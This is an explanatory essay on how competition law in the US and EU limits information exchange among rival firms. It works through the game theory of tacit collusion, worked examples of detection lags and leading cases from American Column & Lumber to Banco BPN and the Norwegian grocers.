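# Competition-law limits on information exchange among rivals, and whether they prevent coordination

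## How rivals coordinate and what competition law can forbid

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) is meant to keep firms competing rather than coordinating. Part of it limits information exchange, which is the sharing of commercial data between rivals, whether directly, through a third party or in public. A petrol station may post its price on a roadside sign, but if its manager calls a competitor to say what the sign will show next Monday, both firms are taking a legal risk.

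Competition law limits information exchange out of concern that rivals who know enough about one another can coordinate, meaning that their conduct moves together towards a joint interest, whether or not they ever agreed on it. It is less clear how far these limits stop rivals from acting as one. For well over a century, US law has mostly assumed that banning secret deals will keep prices fair. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes how pricing programs that learn from market data have cast doubt on that assumption, since they can reach high prices without any such deal.

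### Why a high price is hard to hold

Suppose two firms sell an identical product that costs each of them €4 a unit. Buyers want 160 units a week, minus ten for every euro of the price. At any price above €4, either firm can win all the customers by slightly undercutting the other, which can then do the same. If each considers only this week's profit, the price ends at €4, the competitive price here. A single owner of both firms would charge €10, known as the joint-profit or monopoly price, and would sell 60 units a week instead of 120, for a profit of €360. Any price above the competitive level is called supracompetitive.

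If both firms charge €10, each earns €180, half of the joint profit. But a firm that cuts its price to €9.90 while its rival stays at €10 takes the whole market and earns almost €360, and each firm knows the other could do this. With four firms the temptation is greater, because each one's share is only €90 and the same cut still brings in almost €360.

In the standard account, set out by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a study for the European Commission, firms that compete repeatedly may choose not to cut prices because they expect rivals to respond, and expect to lose more afterwards than they would gain at once. They don't need to communicate to reason this way. Economists call it tacit collusion when these expectations keep prices high without an agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that "tacit coordination" would suit lawyers better,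 since there need not be any collusion in the legal sense.

### Terms, detection, punishment

*Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021), a review of the economic and computer science literature, divides coordination into three tasks that most accounts include. Firms have to settle on terms, detect departures from them, and punish whoever departs, and they use different information for each task.

To settle on terms, rivals must arrive at the same price, or at least at compatible ones. Game theory shows that patient firms can sustain many different prices, but it does not predict which one firms in a given industry will reach. If the product is standard and firms have similar costs, the price that maximizes joint profit may be easy to work out. Otherwise the terms are harder to settle. Ivaldi and colleagues ask, for example, whether a Christmas promotion or an improvement in quality would break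 the spirit of an understanding not to undercut. The most useful information for settling on terms is about the future (intended prices, planned output, expansion, entry or exit), along with data on costs and demand from which a firm could calculate the best joint price.

Firms that exchange none of this information can still gradually raise prices if one raises its price and waits for the others to match it. *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2011) models this kind of price leadership. In the model, all firms know that rivals will at least match an increase, but not who should lead or how far to raise the price. Without communication, the price settles below the best level that collusion could sustain, but above the competitive price.

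Detecting departures, or monitoring, requires current and recent data on what each firm charged, how much it sold and to whom. Figures for individual firms are more useful than industry totals, because a total can show that somebody cut prices without showing who. But the European Commission warns in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors that a total may be enough in a very tight and stable oligopoly (a market with few sellers). If the average price drops below the expected level, the firms can conclude that one of them has deviated and retaliate across the whole market. When demand is steady, a firm that suddenly loses its customers can also infer from its own sales figures, without data from rivals, that one of them has deviated.

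Punishment is a response that makes a price cut unprofitable for the firm that made it. In the simplest form, the other firms stop coordinating and the price falls to cost. They can also go further, with a temporary price war that pushes profits below the normal level or an attack on one firm. In the EU case *Compagnie Maritime Belge*, shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with the ships of a targeted company. Such an attack requires knowing which firm deviated and where it does business. Ivaldi and colleagues add that the loss must be large enough to deter, and that carrying out the punishment must be in the punishers' own interest once the cut has happened. A threat also deters only those who expect it, so a firm can help deter price cuts by telling its rivals how it would respond.

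Punishment is hard for an outsider to recognise because, as Dorner points out, competitors also cut their prices when a rival does. A response is strong evidence of coordination only if it earns the punisher less than its most profitable short-run reply would, and milder responses may sometimes be enough to keep prices up.

### How late the news can arrive

How fast do firms need to learn of a price cut? Suppose n equal firms sell the same good and share a joint profit of π in each period. Let d be the value of next period's profit relative to this one's, so that d = 0.9 means that a euro next period is worth 90 cents now. A firm that keeps to the joint price for ever earns

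(π/n)(1 + d + d² + …) = π / (n(1 − d)).

A firm that cheats takes the whole of π for k periods, until its rivals find out and the price falls to cost for good. It earns

π(1 + d + … + d^(k−1)) = π(1 − d^k) / (1 − d).

Keeping to the price pays at least as well as cheating if 1/n is no smaller than 1 − d^k, which rearranges to

d^k ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Ivaldi and colleagues derive the two parts of this result separately. The threshold is 1 − 1/n for n firms that react after one period, and 1/2^(1/k) for two firms that take k periods to react.

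In the €360 market from above, with d = 0.9, each of two firms earns €1,800 in present value if it keeps coordinating. Cheating earns it about €1,687 over six periods and about €1,878 over seven, so two firms can tolerate a detection lag of at most six periods. With four firms, each earns €900 from coordinating, against €684 from cheating for two periods and €976 for three, so they can tolerate a lag of at most two.

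| Number of firms | 1 − 1/n | Longest tolerable lag, d = 0.9 | Longest tolerable lag, d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 6 periods | 13 periods |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3 periods | 7 periods |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2 periods | 5 periods |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 period | 2 periods |

The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the numbers. If a period is a year, d = 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of about 11 per cent, and two firms could coordinate even if cheating went undetected for six years. Actual coordination is probably more fragile, since a new entrant may disrupt the high price even if neither firm cheats. In a version where an entrant appears for one period with probability µ, Ivaldi and colleagues find that the lowest d at which two firms can coordinate rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − µ). The example also assumes that something hides the price cut. In a market this simple, the undercut firm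 would sell nothing and know within the week. Lags arise where long contracts delay a response, or where demand varies so much that a firm can't tell whether a lost sale is due to cheating or chance. Models of rivals who cannot see each other's prices have to include that uncertainty explicitly.

Still, the formula shows why the age of data matters in law. Old figures reveal cheating only after the cheat has profited from it. In past cases the European Commission treated data on individual firms as historical, and so as harmless, once they were more than a year old. Under its 2023 guidelines, information can instead count as historical if it is several times older than the industry's average pricing cycle or contract length. This is close to counting in units of k, which measure delay by missed chances to respond rather than by days.

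US agencies preferred fixed thresholds. A 2014 article by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, describes a "safety zone" for exchanges managed by a third party, in which the data were more than three months old and each statistic drew on at least five firms, none contributing more than 25 per cent. The American Action Forum recounts that the Department of Justice, followed by the FTC, withdrew the 1993 health care policy statements in which the zone originated. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaborations among competitors. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into a replacement, with data sharing and algorithmic pricing among the possible topics.

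However, age limits don't restrict information that a firm can gather for itself. A program that reads rivals' posted prices every hour brings the detection lag close to zero, and the European Commission accepts that firms may run such programs independently.

### What the statutes reach

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US statute of 1890, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A violation is a felony. The current maximum penalties are a $100 million fine for a corporation, and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual (OpenJurist, *15 USC 1*).

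Courts take these words to require an agreement. Dorner lists the Supreme Court's descriptions of one, including a "meeting of minds in an unlawful arrangement" (1946) and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme" (1984). In practice, proving an agreement usually requires evidence that the firms communicated. How much evidence is needed depends on the kind of case. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) notes that a criminal conviction requires proof of an agreement beyond a reasonable doubt, whereas in July 2026 a federal appeals court let a private suit over a shared hotel-pricing platform proceed on its allegations.

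Rivals can act in parallel without an agreement. Two petrol stations that raise their prices on the same morning may have conspired, or each may have read the other's sign. According to the Federalist Society's summary of *Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that a plaintiff who alleges parallel conduct must also allege facts that suggest a conspiracy. An earlier judgment, *Brooke Group* (1993), quoted in Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust 101 Tacit Collusion*, defines tacit collusion as a process "not in itself unlawful". *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act* (2017) states that mere interdependence is "per se legal", however much it raises prices.

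The judges who drew this line thought tacit collusion was harmful, and Dorner quotes two of them on why they did not prohibit it. Richard Posner's reason was that the text of Section 1 forbids sellers to agree not to compete but does not require them to compete. Stephen Breyer called interdependent pricing undesirable but saw no remedy that a court could enforce, because no judge can sensibly order a firm to set its prices without regard to how competitors will react. Buyers may pay as much under tacit collusion as under a cartel, but a US court can intervene only if it finds other conduct to condemn, and an exchange of information is an obvious candidate.

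Section 5 of the FTC Act is broader. It bans "unfair methods of competition", and the FTC has used it against an information exchange itself. The FTC charged that the chief executives of two hair-transplant companies had told each other about their future product offerings, price floors, discounting practices and expansion plans. It objected that the exchange could make coordination easier and served no legitimate business purpose.

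In the European Union, the main provision is Article 101 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*. It prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by their associations, and concerted practices that have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. In a concerted practice, rivals knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation, without reaching an agreement. According to the European Commission's guidelines, each firm must decide its own conduct. It may adapt "intelligently" to what competitors do or what it expects them to do, but it may not have contact with them that reveals its intended conduct if the object or effect is to create abnormal conditions of competition. Oxford University Press's *Article 101 TFEU*, drawing on the *Woodpulp* case, states that parallel prices remain lawful when they follow from the normal operation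 of an oligopoly and there is no sign of communication. EU law therefore permits silent parallelism much as US law does, but it requires less of an agreement than US law before it can prohibit an information exchange.

### How much harm an authority must prove

Under the US per se rule, courts condemn certain agreements without proof of harm. The FTC lists price fixing, market division and bid rigging as almost always illegal. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing each agreement's actual or likely harm to competition against its benefits.

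A Department of Justice paper explains that an exchange of information can be circumstantial evidence of a price-fixing agreement, in which case the per se rule applies. If plaintiffs instead challenge the exchange itself, the rule of reason applies. In a current suit, plaintiffs allege that turkey producers exchanged confidential price data through Agri Stats, a benchmarking service, and used the data to cut supply. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the complaint includes a rule-of-reason claim alleging a conspiracy to exchange competitively sensitive information. Competitively sensitive information is non-public data, such as future prices, output or costs, that would help a rival predict or police a firm's conduct.

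The EU counterpart of the per se rule is the restriction by object, a category for conduct so likely to harm competition that the authority need not prove its effects, as it must for other conduct. Ibáñez Colomo (2018), in *Restrictions of Competition under Article 101(1) TFEU*, treats this as a divide between rules, which decide legality in advance, and standards, which make it depend on the facts of each case. Unlike the per se rule, EU law allows an exemption even for restrictions by object. Under Article 101(3), any agreement or concerted practice is eligible if it improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and does not allow the firms to eliminate competition.

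Lawyers and economists take three broad positions on how competition law should treat information exchange. Some would forbid the exchange of competitively sensitive information itself, arguing that rivals seldom have an innocent reason to reveal their plans and that the harm is hard to prove afterwards. Others would judge each exchange by its effects, because data that help firms coordinate can also help them cut costs and compete. A third group would regulate more than communication, since firms that can watch each other's prices and respond within the hour may not need to communicate to coordinate.

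## The case for forbidding the exchange itself

A competition authority that catches two sales directors discussing next month's prices can try to show that prices later rose because of the call, or it can treat the call itself as the offence. Kai-Uwe Kühn makes the economic case for the second approach in *Fighting collusion by regulating communication between firms* (2001). Drawing on theory, laboratory experiments and case studies, Kühn argues that authorities should fight collusion mainly indirectly, by targeting the kinds of communication most likely to help it. Kühn would ban communication that could seriously harm competition and that firms could give up with little loss of efficiency.

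These two criteria give a rough ranking. Private talk about future prices and output is the worst, because it helps rivals settle on terms, which is hard to do without talking, and few legitimate tasks require it. Recent figures on individual firms' prices and sales come next, because they show who has cut prices and when. They have some honest uses, such as letting a firm compare its performance with a competitor's, but an industry average often works as well. Averages and totals are less dangerous, particularly when many firms contribute to them, and firms can use them to plan stock and capacity. Public price announcements need separate treatment because customers can use them too.

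The claim that a ban does little harm has some support. The OECD, in *Information sharing in competition policy* (2026), lists the benefits that firms usually cite: better decisions when demand is uncertain, less risky investment, stability in sectors such as finance, and continued supply in an emergency. It adds that the most common benefits do not typically require detailed data on individual firms or their plans. A firm considering building a factory, for example, mostly needs to know how total demand and spare capacity are changing.

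A ban on exchange is awkward in at least one case, when two firms each plan a factory for the same small market and might waste less money if each knew of the other's plan. But either firm can announce its factory to investors and customers instead of telling its rival in private. An understanding between the firms about who will build is also an understanding about output.

### Proving coordination afterwards

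Without a ban on the exchange itself, an authority may have to infer coordination from prices and sales, and economists often disagree about how to interpret them. Robert Porter in 1983 and Glenn Ellison in 1994 studied the same data on a US railway cartel of the 1880s and reached opposite conclusions. Unlike that cartel, which operated openly, modern ones hide. Mario Monti, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in a speech printed in the Swedish Competition Authority's *Fighting Cartels* (2001) that their members meet in exotic places, destroy incriminating documents or store them elsewhere, and arrange their conduct to look like normal market behaviour.

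In *Woodpulp*, the European Commission inferred a concerted practice partly from producers announcing similar prices at about the same time. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, appointed its own experts, who found that the market's structure could explain the pattern. In 1993 the Court annulled most of the Commission's decision.

Spain's competition authority had similar trouble in a cigarette case. Logista, the dominant tobacco wholesaler, gave the major manufacturers daily sales figures, broken down by product and province. The authority condemned the arrangement for its effects in 2019, but the National High Court annulled the decision in 2025. According to the OECD, the court found no analysis of how the market would have developed without the exchange. Some of the alleged effects also persisted after firms lost access to the data, and they began only in 2008, although the exchange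 dated from the late 1990s. The court may have been right that the data did no harm. But an authority that has to prove effects every time will probably bring fewer cases, including fewer where there was harm.

A ban on the exchange itself avoids much of this dispute. It is also easier to obey, since a sales director can follow an instruction not to discuss future prices with competitors but can't easily predict how an economist will later model the market.

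### How EU law shortens the proof

EU law goes a long way towards banning the exchange itself. It requires each firm to decide its own conduct independently. To prove a concerted practice, an authority must show contact between rivals, later conduct on the market, and a causal link between the two. The Court of Justice made the causal link much easier to establish in *Anic* (1999), a case about a cartel in polypropylene, a plastic. It presumed that firms that take part in such contacts and stay in the market use what they have learned in deciding what to do, unless they prove otherwise.

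The *Anic* presumption that firms use what they learn from rivals is a reasonable guess about business behaviour. A manager who knows that a rival will raise its price on Monday can hardly ignore this when setting Monday's price. But the manager might use the information to compete, by keeping the old price and taking the rival's customers. The presumption therefore links the contact to the firm's conduct without showing that buyers suffered. If the exchange is classed as a restriction by object, the law does not require proof of effects.

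The *Anic* cartel involved regular contact over several years. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), a Dutch court asked whether the presumption could also apply after a single meeting. Out-Law News reports that the five Dutch mobile networks had met in 2001 and discussed cutting the fees they paid to phone dealers. The Court of Justice applied the presumption. According to Mondaq's *EC Antitrust Law Update*, one meeting can suffice if its purpose is to align a single aspect of competition, in this case dealers' fees. Rivals who want to manage many prices over several years would normally have to talk more often.

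The networks' customers did not pay the dealer fees directly, but this was no defence. IPPT's *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009), a summary of the judgment, states that a concerted practice can have an anti-competitive object without any direct link to consumer prices. The practice only has to be capable of restricting competition, even if it does not actually do so. An authority therefore does not need to work out what a phone contract would have cost without the meeting.

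*Dole* (2015) applied this reasoning to vaguer talk. Banana importers announced quotation prices each week, and their employees phoned rivals beforehand to discuss price trends and factors that would affect the next quotation. Dole argued that these prices were far removed from what customers paid, but the Court disagreed. Mondaq's *Court of Justice dismisses appeal in banana importers cartel case* gives two reasons: firms could infer market trends and intended price changes from the quotations, and some contracts tied the actual price directly to them. Steptoe's *Highest EU court supports an expanded view* adds that the employees who made the calls also took part in their companies' internal pricing meetings.

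Chilling Competition (2015), a competition-law blog, objected that the calls were in a sense "pure gossip". The worry is fair, because traders talk about their trade and a rule against all such talk would be absurd. But it counts against Dole that people with a say in pricing were calling competitors shortly before each company announced a price. Even if the calls changed nothing, the companies would have lost little by giving them up.

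### Exchange without a cartel

The dispute that forced a decision on this issue concerned Portuguese banks. Every month for more than ten years, between 2002 and 2013, 14 lenders exchanged information on home loans, consumer credit and corporate lending. They shared their credit spreads (the margin between the rate a borrower pays and the bank's own refinancing rate), the risk variables they used to set those spreads, and the amount each had lent in the previous month. In 2019 Portugal's competition authority fined them a total of €225 million. It classed the exchange by itself as a restriction by object, and did not allege that the banks had fixed prices or divided the market.

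Most of the banks went to court, arguing that the exchange was not harmful enough in itself and that the authority should have examined its effects. The Court of Justice ruled in July 2024 in *Banco BPN*, summarised in the European Court of Justice's *The exchange of information over a period of more than ten years* (2024). The Court held that firms in a normally functioning market must remain uncertain about what their rivals will do, and that an exchange that removes this uncertainty can be a restriction by object even without a cartel.

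The Court requires the information to be both confidential and strategic. Information is confidential if firms active on the market did not already know it, and strategic if it can reveal, once combined with what is already known, how a competitor intends to act on something firms compete over. A bank's plan to change its credit spreads easily meets this test. Last month's lending volumes are a less obvious case, but the Court accepted that a bank might combine them with other data to deduce a rival's intentions. It left the Portuguese court to decide whether the facts met the test.

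Lawyers disagree about how clear the rule is. Murray (2024), in *Standalone Information Exchange*, finds the judgment a useful lesson in identifying a restriction by object, but asks how its reasoning would apply in less familiar settings such as labour markets. The law firm Noerr complains in *Growing antitrust risk of information exchanges* (2025) that the judgment leaves companies less certain of what they may do. Noerr has a point about past data, because a firm must guess what a clever rival could infer from it, but plans for future prices don't raise this difficulty.

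The case was also expensive and slow. Although the authority did not have to prove effects, the proceedings took so long that it lost the fines. The Portuguese court upheld the fines in September 2024, but in February 2025 the Lisbon Court of Appeal declared the case time-barred. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the appeal court applied the limitation rules in force when the exchange took place. Lusa's *Portugal* (2025) reports that the Constitutional Court definitively refused in August 2025 to review that judgment. A year later, Portugal brought in a law to stop other pending competition cases from lapsing in the same way, according to Executive Digest's *Lei para evitar prescrição de processos sobre concorrência pendentes* (2026).

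### Tractors and borrowers

EU law judges some exchanges by their effects instead. *John Deere* (1998) concerned a scheme in which makers of farm tractors in the UK pooled registration data. The data showed each member's sales and market share, down to the territories of individual dealers, but no prices or plans. The Commission condemned the scheme for its effects, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision. Four firms held about 80 per cent of the market, and entry was difficult. If a manufacturer won sales by cutting its price, its rivals would soon see the increase in the figures and could respond before it had gained much. In a market with many sellers, more transparency might have sharpened competition.

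The Commission did not have to show that tractor prices had risen, only that the scheme was likely to restrict competition. It still had to examine the market more closely than it would need to if rivals had discussed next month's prices by phone.

*Asnef-Equifax* (2006) concerned a Spanish register through which lenders shared information about borrowers' debts and defaults. Knowing an applicant's history helps a bank judge risk and makes it easier for a borrower with a good record to switch lenders. The OECD points out that the Court of Justice considered this purpose when deciding whether the register restricted competition at all, rather than leaving it until the later question of an exemption. The Court found such registers acceptable in principle if the market was not highly concentrated, the data did not identify the lenders, and all lenders could gain access on equal terms. The information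 was individual and fairly current, but it described customers rather than the rivals' plans, so a ban defined by subject matter can exclude such registers.

### The Commission's tests

The European Commission brought this case law together in its 2023 guidelines. Most of the guidelines' tests concern how much rivals could learn from the data and how soon they could act on it.

The risk of an exchange depends first on what information is shared. According to HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023), the data that the Commission generally regards as sensitive include prices, costs, capacity, output, market shares, customers and plans to enter or leave a market. Exchanging information about future prices or quantities is especially likely to lead to collusion. Individual figures carry more risk than aggregated ones, and frequent exchanges more than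 occasional ones. These risks are greater in a concentrated, stable market with similar products.

The Commission no longer treats data as safe to exchange once it reaches a fixed age, and it does not automatically exempt exchanges based on their frequency. Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements* explains that how useful data is to a competitor varies from case to case.

Publishing information doesn't necessarily remove the competition concern. Information is genuinely public only if competitors and customers can both get it easily, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new Horizontal Guidelines* notes that it isn't if the cost of collecting it deters people. Even when data is public, rivals may reduce uncertainty by privately exchanging a more detailed version. Companies can also use public statements to communicate with competitors. Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms'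 articles, describes the Commission's example of companies that announce a pricing plan that is conditional on what their competitors do. Customers have little use for such a condition.

A firm can also break the rules by receiving a competitor's plans, even if it didn't ask for them. Crowell's *When talking things through is the problem, not the solution* (2024) advises a firm in this position to distance itself explicitly. The Commission then considers how the other participants understood the response. This means it is not enough for a manager to say nothing and privately decide to ignore the information, because the competitor may still expect cooperation. In *Eturas* (2016), the Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to travel agencies that received a message through a shared booking system.

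The OECD reviewed enforcement since 2010 and tabulated selected cases in which the exchange itself was the alleged offence. These cases follow the ranking fairly closely.

| Case | Information exchanged | Basis of the authority's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Danish clothing retailers (2020) | Future prices, discounts and quantities | Object |
| Portuguese banks (2019) | Current and future loan terms, lending volumes | Object |
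| UK suppliers of the drug nortriptyline (2020) | Prices, volumes, timing of supply, entry plans | Object |
| Spanish car makers and distributors (2015) | Current and future distribution and after-sales data | Object |
| Turkish banks (2017) | Loan prices, amounts and maturities | Object |
| French meal-voucher providers (2019) | Monthly market shares | Effects |
| Hungarian contact-lens suppliers (2014) | Recent sales and revenue | Effects |
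| Norwegian grocers (2024) | Current shelf prices | Effects |
| Spanish tobacco manufacturers (2019, annulled 2025) | Daily sales | Effects |

Most of the decisions based on object involved future conduct. The four based on effects involved current or past data, although the French case also included agreements to keep new firms out of the market. These nine cases from different countries show that the distinction between plans and records is workable, but not that authorities drew it in the right place.

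### Recent cases

The strongest recent decision based on effects comes from Norway, which applies parallel rules as a member of the European Economic Area. Three grocery chains with about 95 per cent of the market let each other's "price hunters" walk through their shops with hand scanners, collecting prices several times a day. The chains argued that any customer could see those prices. The Norwegian competition authority replied that a chain had less reason to cut a price if its rivals would match the cut within hours, and less to fear from raising one. It fined them 4.9 billion kroner (about €420 million) in 2024, and the Competition Appeals Tribunal later upheld the decision.

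The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined four banks just over £100 million in February 2025. Traders had shared sensitive information about UK government bonds in private online chats between 2009 and 2013. A fifth bank, Deutsche Bank, was not fined because it had reported its part. Later in 2025 the CMA closed an investigation into seven housebuilders without deciding whether they had broken the law. The housebuilders promised not to share certain information, including the prices they had sold homes for, and to pay £100 million towards affordable housing.

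Several EU decisions in 2025 combined information exchange with other conduct, so they are weaker evidence of how a ban on exchange would work alone. In April the Commission fined car makers and their trade association €458 million for a cartel over recycling old vehicles. In June it fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for exchanging sensitive information, dividing up national markets and agreeing not to hire each other's staff. The OECD also records a softer outcome in Belgium, where the competition authority accepted commitments from the trade association Belgapom on how it determines a price index for potatoes.

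The law on signalling through public statements remains less settled. In January 2024 the Commission searched the offices of tyre manufacturers that it suspected of coordinating prices, partly through public communications. Michelin challenged the search, and in July 2025 the EU's General Court upheld the order only in part, because the Commission had too little evidence for some of the period under suspicion. A search order requires only grounds for suspicion, so the judgment doesn't establish that anyone broke the law.

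### Harmless exchange

The usual objection to a ban is that it also deters firms from useful exchanges. Lawyers who cannot tell a client which exchanges are legal will advise avoiding even some that probably are, and a trade association may then stop publishing statistics that helped small firms plan. The OECD accepts that strong presumptions can be too broad if they are applied without regard to the market and any plausible benefits.

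Supporters of a ban reply that firms can usually change what they share instead of giving up the exchange. A trade association can publish totals, remove names, or wait until the figures are too old to reveal a price cut in time for rivals to respond. If a joint project requires sensitive data, the companies can give it to a "clean team", a separate group that keeps it from the people who set prices.

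Aggregation hides individual firms' sales better when more firms contribute. If only two firms contribute to a total, each can subtract its own sales to work out the other's, but with ten, the subtraction gives only the combined sales of the other nine. Delay also makes the data less useful, because a manufacturer that wants to know whether demand fell this month learns little from last year's figures. Whether that loss is serious depends on the industry, and the firms affected have an incentive to exaggerate it.

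The reply is most convincing for private talk about future prices and output, which honest firms hardly need. But a ban confined to such talk would not have covered the British tractor makers or the Norwegian grocers, since neither group had to reveal any plans. To cover them, the law must either extend the ban to current and past data, which more often have legitimate uses, or examine the effects of the exchange.

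## The case for judging each exchange by its effects

A chicken processor can't tell from its own accounts whether it uses more feed per kilo of meat than its competitors. An industry survey would show this, and a processor that uses more might then cut its costs and perhaps its prices. But the survey contains recent data on rivals' operations, so a ban wide enough to cover the British tractor makers' exchange would probably cover the survey too. Supporters of an effects test would allow the survey unless someone can show that it harms, or is likely to harm, competition in the chicken market.

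Many ordinary business decisions depend on data of this kind. Consultants and trade associations survey production, costs, pay and sales, according to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*, a think-tank article that favours the effects test. A company considering entering a market can use the results to judge whether there is room for another producer, and existing producers can use them to avoid all expanding in the same year. Buyers also benefit if they can see the figures, since a restaurant chain that knows the average price of chicken breast, for example, has a reason to refuse to pay more.

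The best argument for judging each exchange by its effects is that the same data can be harmful in one market and useful in another. Four tractor makers can use each other's sales figures to detect when one of them undercuts a common price. Forty sawmills probably can't sustain a common price this way, since each has much more to gain by undercutting the rest, but the figures may still help them avoid cutting too much timber. A ban on a type of data treats both industries alike. Its mistakes are also hard to notice, because nobody records the useful surveys that trade associations decide not to run on legal advice.

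### Sharing without collusion

In the 1980s economists asked what happens when firms share information but don't coordinate, so that each uses the data to maximize its own profit. Xavier Vives studied information about demand in *Duopoly Information Equilibrium* (1984), and Carl Shapiro studied information about costs in *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly* (1986). In these models, whether buyers gain depends on what the firms share and on whether they compete by choosing output or by setting prices.

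A variant of the earlier market shows why. Buyers want 160 units a week, minus ten for every euro of the price, and a unit costs €4 to make. Two firms now choose how much to produce, and the price adjusts until everything sells. On average, each firm makes 40 units and the price is €8. In the cost version, each firm's unit cost is equally likely to be €2 or €6, and only that firm knows which. In the demand version, costs stay at €4, but each firm has its own piece of market news, which is equally likely to mean 20 more or 20 fewer units of total demand.

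The example also works if the firms set prices instead. Suppose their products differ a little, so a firm that raises its price by a euro loses ten units, five of them to its rival. The table gives weekly averages. Buyers' surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay.

| Firms choose | They share | Buyers' surplus, before and after sharing | Combined profit, before and after sharing |
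|---|---|---|---|
| Output | News about demand | €330, €338 | €340, €338 |
| Output | Their own costs | €330, €324 | €340, €364 |
| Prices | News about demand | €353, €338 | €325, €338 |
| Prices | Their own costs | €330, €329 | €340, €339 |

In the second row, a firm that keeps its cost secret makes 50 units if the cost is low and 30 if it is high. When both firms have low costs, they make 100 units in total and the price falls to €6. If they share their costs, each knows that its rival's cost is also low and makes only about 47 units, so buyers pay €6.67. But when only one firm has a low cost, sharing leads it to make 60 units instead of 50 and its high-cost rival to make 20 instead of 30, which lowers total production costs without changing the price. Shapiro's general result is likewise that sharing cost data raises profits and total surplus but hurts consumers.

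Sharing news about demand has different effects, which depend on whether firms choose output or prices. Firms that choose output respond to good news by producing more, which holds the price down when buyers most want the product. Buyers gain from the exchange and the firms lose slightly, which fits Vives's finding that such firms would rather not share the news. Firms that set prices respond to the same news by charging more, so they gain from sharing it and buyers lose.

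The average weekly price is €8 in every row, with or without sharing, so an authority that compared only average prices before and after the exchange would find no effect.

These models support the claim that harm shouldn't be assumed, but they leave out coordination, which is the main danger. If the two firms used the data to coordinate on €10, the price that maximizes their joint profit, buyers' surplus would be €180 a week, compared with €320 when the firms compete without any uncertainty. No row of the table shows a loss of more than about €15. Anyone applying an effects test therefore has to ask mainly whether an exchange makes coordination more likely. US courts have been developing ways to judge this for a century.

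### Five US cases

In *American Column & Lumber* (1921), the Supreme Court considered a scheme among 365 producers that together made about a third of US hardwood. The producers sent their trade association daily reports of individual sales, along with price lists and figures for production and stocks, and the association circulated the details to all of them. It also held frequent meetings and asked members to estimate their future production, and its manager urged them not to overproduce. The Court held, six to three, that this was a combination to restrict output and raise prices. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, pointing out that no member had to follow any price or quota and that the Sherman Act does not require rivals to compete blindly.

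Four years later, the Court allowed a similar-looking scheme in *Maple Flooring* (1925). The 22 flooring makers had about 70 per cent of the market, a much larger share than the hardwood producers had. They exchanged average costs, freight rates, stocks and the prices of completed sales. But the association's summaries did not show what each firm had charged, buyers could also see the statistics, and the government had no evidence that members discussed future prices or that prices had become uniform. The Court thought better knowledge of the market could help producers avoid waste. It was less tolerant in *Sugar Institute* (1936), where refiners had also agreed to stick to the prices they announced.

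In *Container* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes in the south-eastern United States exchanged prices directly, without an association or compiled statistics. A firm would ask a competitor what it had last charged a particular customer, and the competitor usually answered, expecting the same in return. The 18 firms had about 90 per cent of the market. The Court condemned the exchange because there were few large sellers, the product was standard and firms competed mainly on price, so a firm that knew its rival's price would tend to match it. However, prices had been falling gradually, and the number of producers had risen from 30 to 51 in eight years. Three justices dissented because they saw no proof of harm.

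*Container* left lawyers unsure whether exchanging prices was illegal per se. *Gypsum* (1978) settled that it was not. Plasterboard makers had phoned one another to check the prices customers said rivals had offered them. They argued that they needed these checks to comply with US price-discrimination law, which lets a seller cut its price to one customer in good faith to match a rival's offer. The Court rejected that argument but refused to restore the criminal convictions, because the trial judge had told the jury to presume intent from an effect on prices. It added that exchanges of price data can sometimes make markets more competitive, and that the structure of the industry and the nature of the information matter most.

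A federal appeals court developed this into a fuller test in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001). Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, sued 14 oil and petrochemical companies that together employed 80 to 90 per cent of the industry's managers, professionals and technical staff. She alleged that the companies had exchanged detailed salary data, including budgets for future pay, and had met to discuss them. The court first asked whether the market was suited to coordination, with few competitors, interchangeable products (here, jobs) and customers or workers who could not easily go elsewhere. It then asked whether the information was current, whether it could be traced to particular firms, and whether it was public. The meetings made the exchange more suspicious. The companies had also kept the data from their employees, who could not use them to negotiate. The court revived the suit on the basis of Todd's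 allegations alone, so it never decided whether the exchange had held down pay.

The *Todd* factors explain the earlier cases fairly well. The hardwood producers lost despite their small market share because they shared recent, individual data and talked about future output. The flooring makers won because they shared averages of past data and let buyers see them.

### The safety zone

A hospital can't carry out a *Todd* analysis before filling in a pay survey. The US agencies' health care statements of 1993, which they expanded in 1996, offered a simpler test, called a safety zone. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages if a third party managed it, it met limits on the age of the data and on the number and size of contributors, and the results were too aggregated for anyone to identify a contributor. A survey outside the zone was not automatically illegal,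 but the rule of reason applied to it.

Companies soon used the zone outside health care. One antitrust expert on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) recalls relying on it for nearly three decades "across a broad swath of industries".

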